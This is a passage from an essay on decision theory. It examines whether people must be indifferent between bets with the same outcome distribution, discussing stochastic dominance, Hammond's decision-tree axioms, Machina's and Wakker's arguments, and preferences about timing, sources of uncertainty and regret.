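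If the coin lands heads and the die shows an odd number, the person is £99 better off for having paid. So paying for the coin bet doesn't guarantee that they end up with less.

Suppose the person can also take a third bet, which costs £1 and pays £100 if the same die lands on an even number. This leaves them £1 worse off than the free die bet in every state, so anyone who prefers more money would choose the free die bet over it. The third bet has the same distribution as the coin bet with its fee. But to conclude that the coin bet with its fee is also worse than the free die bet, we must assume that two bets with the same distribution are equally good. Stochastic dominance between actions therefore already includes same-distribution indifference and can't be an independent argument for it.

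Some action-level preferences lead to less money in every state. For example, a person may turn down a guaranteed £100 that requires a lie and take a guaranteed £90 for telling the truth. This choice is irrational only if money is all that should count.

If outcomes include the action that led to them, the comparison can reverse. Let u(£x) = x/100, and suppose the person values having the coin bet at an extra 0.02. With the fee, the coin bet's two outcomes are worth 1.01 and 0.01, while the die bet's are worth 1 and 0, so the coin bet now dominates. Broome's rule for outcomes would allow this description only if winning by a coin toss gave the person a reason to prefer the result. We would therefore have to decide whether the preference is rational before we could apply dominance.

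Le Menestrel makes a similar reply to Marschak, who in 1950 called his mountain climber's preferences "not rational". The climber can rank survival chances of 100%, 95% and 80% from best to worst when considering survival alone. They choose the 95% route over the safe one because of what it is like to climb, and over the 80% route because they are prudent. Similarly, an entrepreneur may start a risky business and still do everything possible to keep it from failing.

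### Hammond's decision trees

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives the axioms from the way a person should behave in decision trees. A decision tree is a branching diagram in which some branch points are choices, others are chance events, and every branch ends in a consequence. Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a plain-language summary by the AI model Claude Opus 5, which Hammond called very good. The first three premises it lists are:

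- *Consequentialism.* If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- *Consistency.* What is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead, and not on how the person got there.
- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule for acceptable behaviour covers every finite tree.

These imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility. (Completeness comes almost entirely from a further assumption that some option is always acceptable. As a comment below the post notes, a person who found two options incomparable and picked one arbitrarily would behave just like a person who found them equally good.)

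Allais's choices illustrate the derivation. In one tree, a person first draws one of 100 tickets. With 66 of the tickets, they get $2,400. With the other 34, they choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of those 34 tickets. In another tree, they choose before drawing. Both trees offer a certain $2,400 overall or the gamble in Allais's first choice, so by consequentialism the person must choose the same one in both.

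If the 66 tickets pay nothing instead, the two trees offer the options in Allais's second choice, and the same reasoning applies. The choice that remains after the draw hasn't changed, so by consistency the person must make it the same way whatever the 66 tickets would have paid. They therefore take the chance of $2,500 in both of Allais's choices or in neither.

The two trees offer the same consequences only if we multiply the probabilities along each branch and ignore the order of events. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, explicitly defines the consequence of a chance event followed by a lottery as the distribution with the final probabilities. He then works backwards through the tree until every plan has a single consequence of this kind. Two coin tosses therefore have the same consequence as the draw of a spade by definition, and so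 do a coin bet and a die bet. The theorem derives independence, but it assumes same-distribution indifference whenever the probabilities are given.

Hammond states the assumption openly. The philosopher Isaac Levi quotes the opening of the 1988 paper, where Hammond calls it an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory that acts are valued by their consequences. If someone cares about more than money, Hammond would put whatever ought to affect the decision into the consequences, including regret and, according to the summary Grilo posted, even the decision process. "£100 from a coin" and "£100 from a die" are then different consequences, and the theorem allows a preference between them.

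The third premise then becomes a problem, because it covers trees that can't exist, such as one in which rolling a die leads to "£100 from a coin". Le Menestrel cites a 1996 comment on Hammond's theory by Munier, who argued that consequences in an expected utility framework cannot contain the full memory of the process leading to them. Leaving the coin out of the consequences means assuming that it doesn't matter, but if they include it, Hammond's argument permits the preference it was meant to exclude.

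The 2022 paper presents the theory as a way to avoid consequences a person can predict they will regret. It models this on Savage's response when he found that his own answers to Allais's questions violated independence. Savage described a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. A person who pays £1 for the coin bet makes this kind of error only if they would rather keep the £1 when they think about it on its own.

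### Risks already borne

The person with rank-dependent utility from the second section shows what Hammond's consistency premise excludes. Before the draw, the certain $2,400 is worth 2,400 to them and the gamble is worth about 2,398, so they plan to take the certain amount. Then they learn that their ticket is one of the 34. If they evaluate the remaining options afresh, the gamble is worth 2,500 × (33/34)^1.2, or about 2,412, so they abandon their plan.

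Machina's reply, as Dekel and colleagues describe it, is that later preferences should depend on the risks a person has already borne. The person had a 66% chance of getting $2,400 from the first part of the draw, and that chance still counts after it has come to nothing. Suppose the draw would have led to N with probability 1 − α, but instead leads to a choice between L and M. Then L is at least as good as M exactly when

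V(αL + (1 − α)N) ≥ V(αM + (1 − α)N),

where V is the value the person gave to whole lotteries before the draw. Here that means comparing 2,400 with 2,398 again, so the person keeps to the plan. Machina's mother does the same when she refuses to toss the coin again.

This reply rejects Hammond's consistency premise. Two people with the same tastes and the same remaining options may then choose differently. One may take the certain $2,400 because of a draw that is already over, while the other, who never faced the draw, takes the gamble. Hammond would say that the draw is no longer relevant. Machina's position is more convincing when the lost chance has a lasting meaning, as it does for the two children, than when it was only a chance of the same $2,400.

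Machina's reply only explains how a rank-dependent person can keep to a plan. It doesn't defend a preference for coins over dice, since such a person doesn't care which device produces the odds or how many stages there are. Dekel and colleagues point out that Machina and the others in this debate assume the reduction of compound lotteries. A defender of action-level preferences could still borrow the more general idea that how a person reached an outcome can matter.

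### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, identifies a different drawback of violating independence. The paper shows that every violation leads to some choice in which the person turns down free information, which someone who satisfies independence never has to do. Suppose the rank-dependent person can ask, for free, whether the ticket is one of the 66 before choosing between the certain $2,400 and the gamble. They know that if it isn't, they will want the gamble. Asking therefore leaves them with the whole gamble, worth $2,398 to them, while not asking lets them take the certain $2,400. They would give up about $2 to avoid finding out.

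People have ordinary reasons for not wanting to know something, such as fear, effort or a wish to avoid responsibility. Wakker answers that the model should include these explicitly and keep independence. Another objection is that the argument assumes people approve in advance of what they will do later. Wakker replies that they only need to foresee it. The rank-dependent person can foresee taking the gamble and dislike the prospect, but can prevent it only by not asking for the news. However, Machina's version of this person wouldn't switch to the gamble after hearing the news, so they would have no reason to refuse the news.

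Wakker concedes the argument may look circular, because a defender of independence could explain away any violation by saying that the information must have changed something else. He suggests one could read the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

None of this tests indifference between actions with the same outcome distribution, because Wakker's lotteries are probability distributions from the start. He treats asking for the information and then choosing as identical to choosing a one-stage mixture. A person who cares how many stages there are would not accept that the two are identical.

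People with action-level preferences can still want useful information. Suppose both bets are free, and a person values having the coin bet at an extra 0.02. Without information they choose the coin bet, which is worth 0.52. If they can learn how the die will land before choosing, half the time they will hear "even" and take the die bet, which is then worth 1. Otherwise they will take the coin bet, worth 0.52. The average is 0.76, so they will want to learn how the die will land.

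This is true of any fixed bonus or cost c(a). If the person will receive news i with probability μᵢ, and Eᵢ(a) is the expected utility of action a after that news, then

Σ μᵢ max[Eᵢ(a) + c(a)] ≥ max[Σ μᵢEᵢ(a) + c(a)],

where max means the value of the best action. The left side lets the person pick a different action after each piece of news, and they can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway. So a person can violate same-distribution indifference and still never refuse free information, provided that they don't mind the act of asking.

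### Stages, sources and regret

Preferences based on fixed action costs are the easiest to defend against charges of irrationality. They are stable and transitive, they conflict with dominance only if the description of outcomes leaves out the action, and they never lead a person to avoid information.

A person who satisfies independence for one-stage lotteries may still refuse information because of a preference about when to learn a result. The person who values a chance by taking its square root would rather learn late. For them, a 50% chance of £100 with the result in a year is worth about 0.71. Suppose free advice would raise the chance to 60% but also reveal the result today. The chance with the advice is worth only 0.60 to them, so they turn the advice down. Someone who squares the chance instead would prefer to learn early.

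Neither of them changes plans, because whatever has the higher expected utility next year also has the higher value today. Both satisfy Hammond's consistency premise but violate consequentialism, unless the timing of the news is part of the consequence. Nor can a trader lead either of them through a series of trades that ends where it began. Caring about timing can even make consistency possible. For people whose attitudes to risk are separate from their attitudes to time, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) had to derive special conditions under which such people could be both consistent over time and indifferent to when risk resolves, though plausible departures from these conditions caused only small inconsistencies.

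Hammond's argument has more force against source preferences, because his trees distinguish events with given probabilities from events without them. In Ellsberg's example, suppose a person finds a bet on white and a bet on black equally good. By independence, tossing a coin to choose between them is as good as either bet. This is Raiffa's gamble, which has a 50% chance of winning whichever ball comes out, so under Hammond's definitions it has the same consequence as a bet on the coin alone. The person must then find the urn and the coin equally good. The argument derives this indifference between sources, but someone who dislikes the urn can still object that Raiffa's gamble depends on the urn and the coin bet doesn't. Wakker notes that his own argument also applies to unknown probabilities, with the sure-thing principle in place of independence. People whose source preferences violate that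 principle will therefore sometimes refuse free information.

The money pump argument is most relevant to regret, because the preferences among the six bets on a die go in a circle. Whether a trader could profit from them depends on how regret works when there are more than two options. Hammond's premises also rule out such circles if consequences record only what a person receives. But Hammond treats the feeling of regret in Loomes and Sugden's theory as part of the consequence, and reserves the word "regrettable" for the results of mistakes that a person could have recognised in advance.

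Regret alone gives no reason to avoid information when there are only two actions. Suppose a person would choose a without news but switch to b after some kinds of news. Getting the news before choosing makes no difference compared with always choosing a if they stay with a. If they switch, the probability-weighted sum of φ(b(s), a(s)) over the states that remain possible is in their favour.
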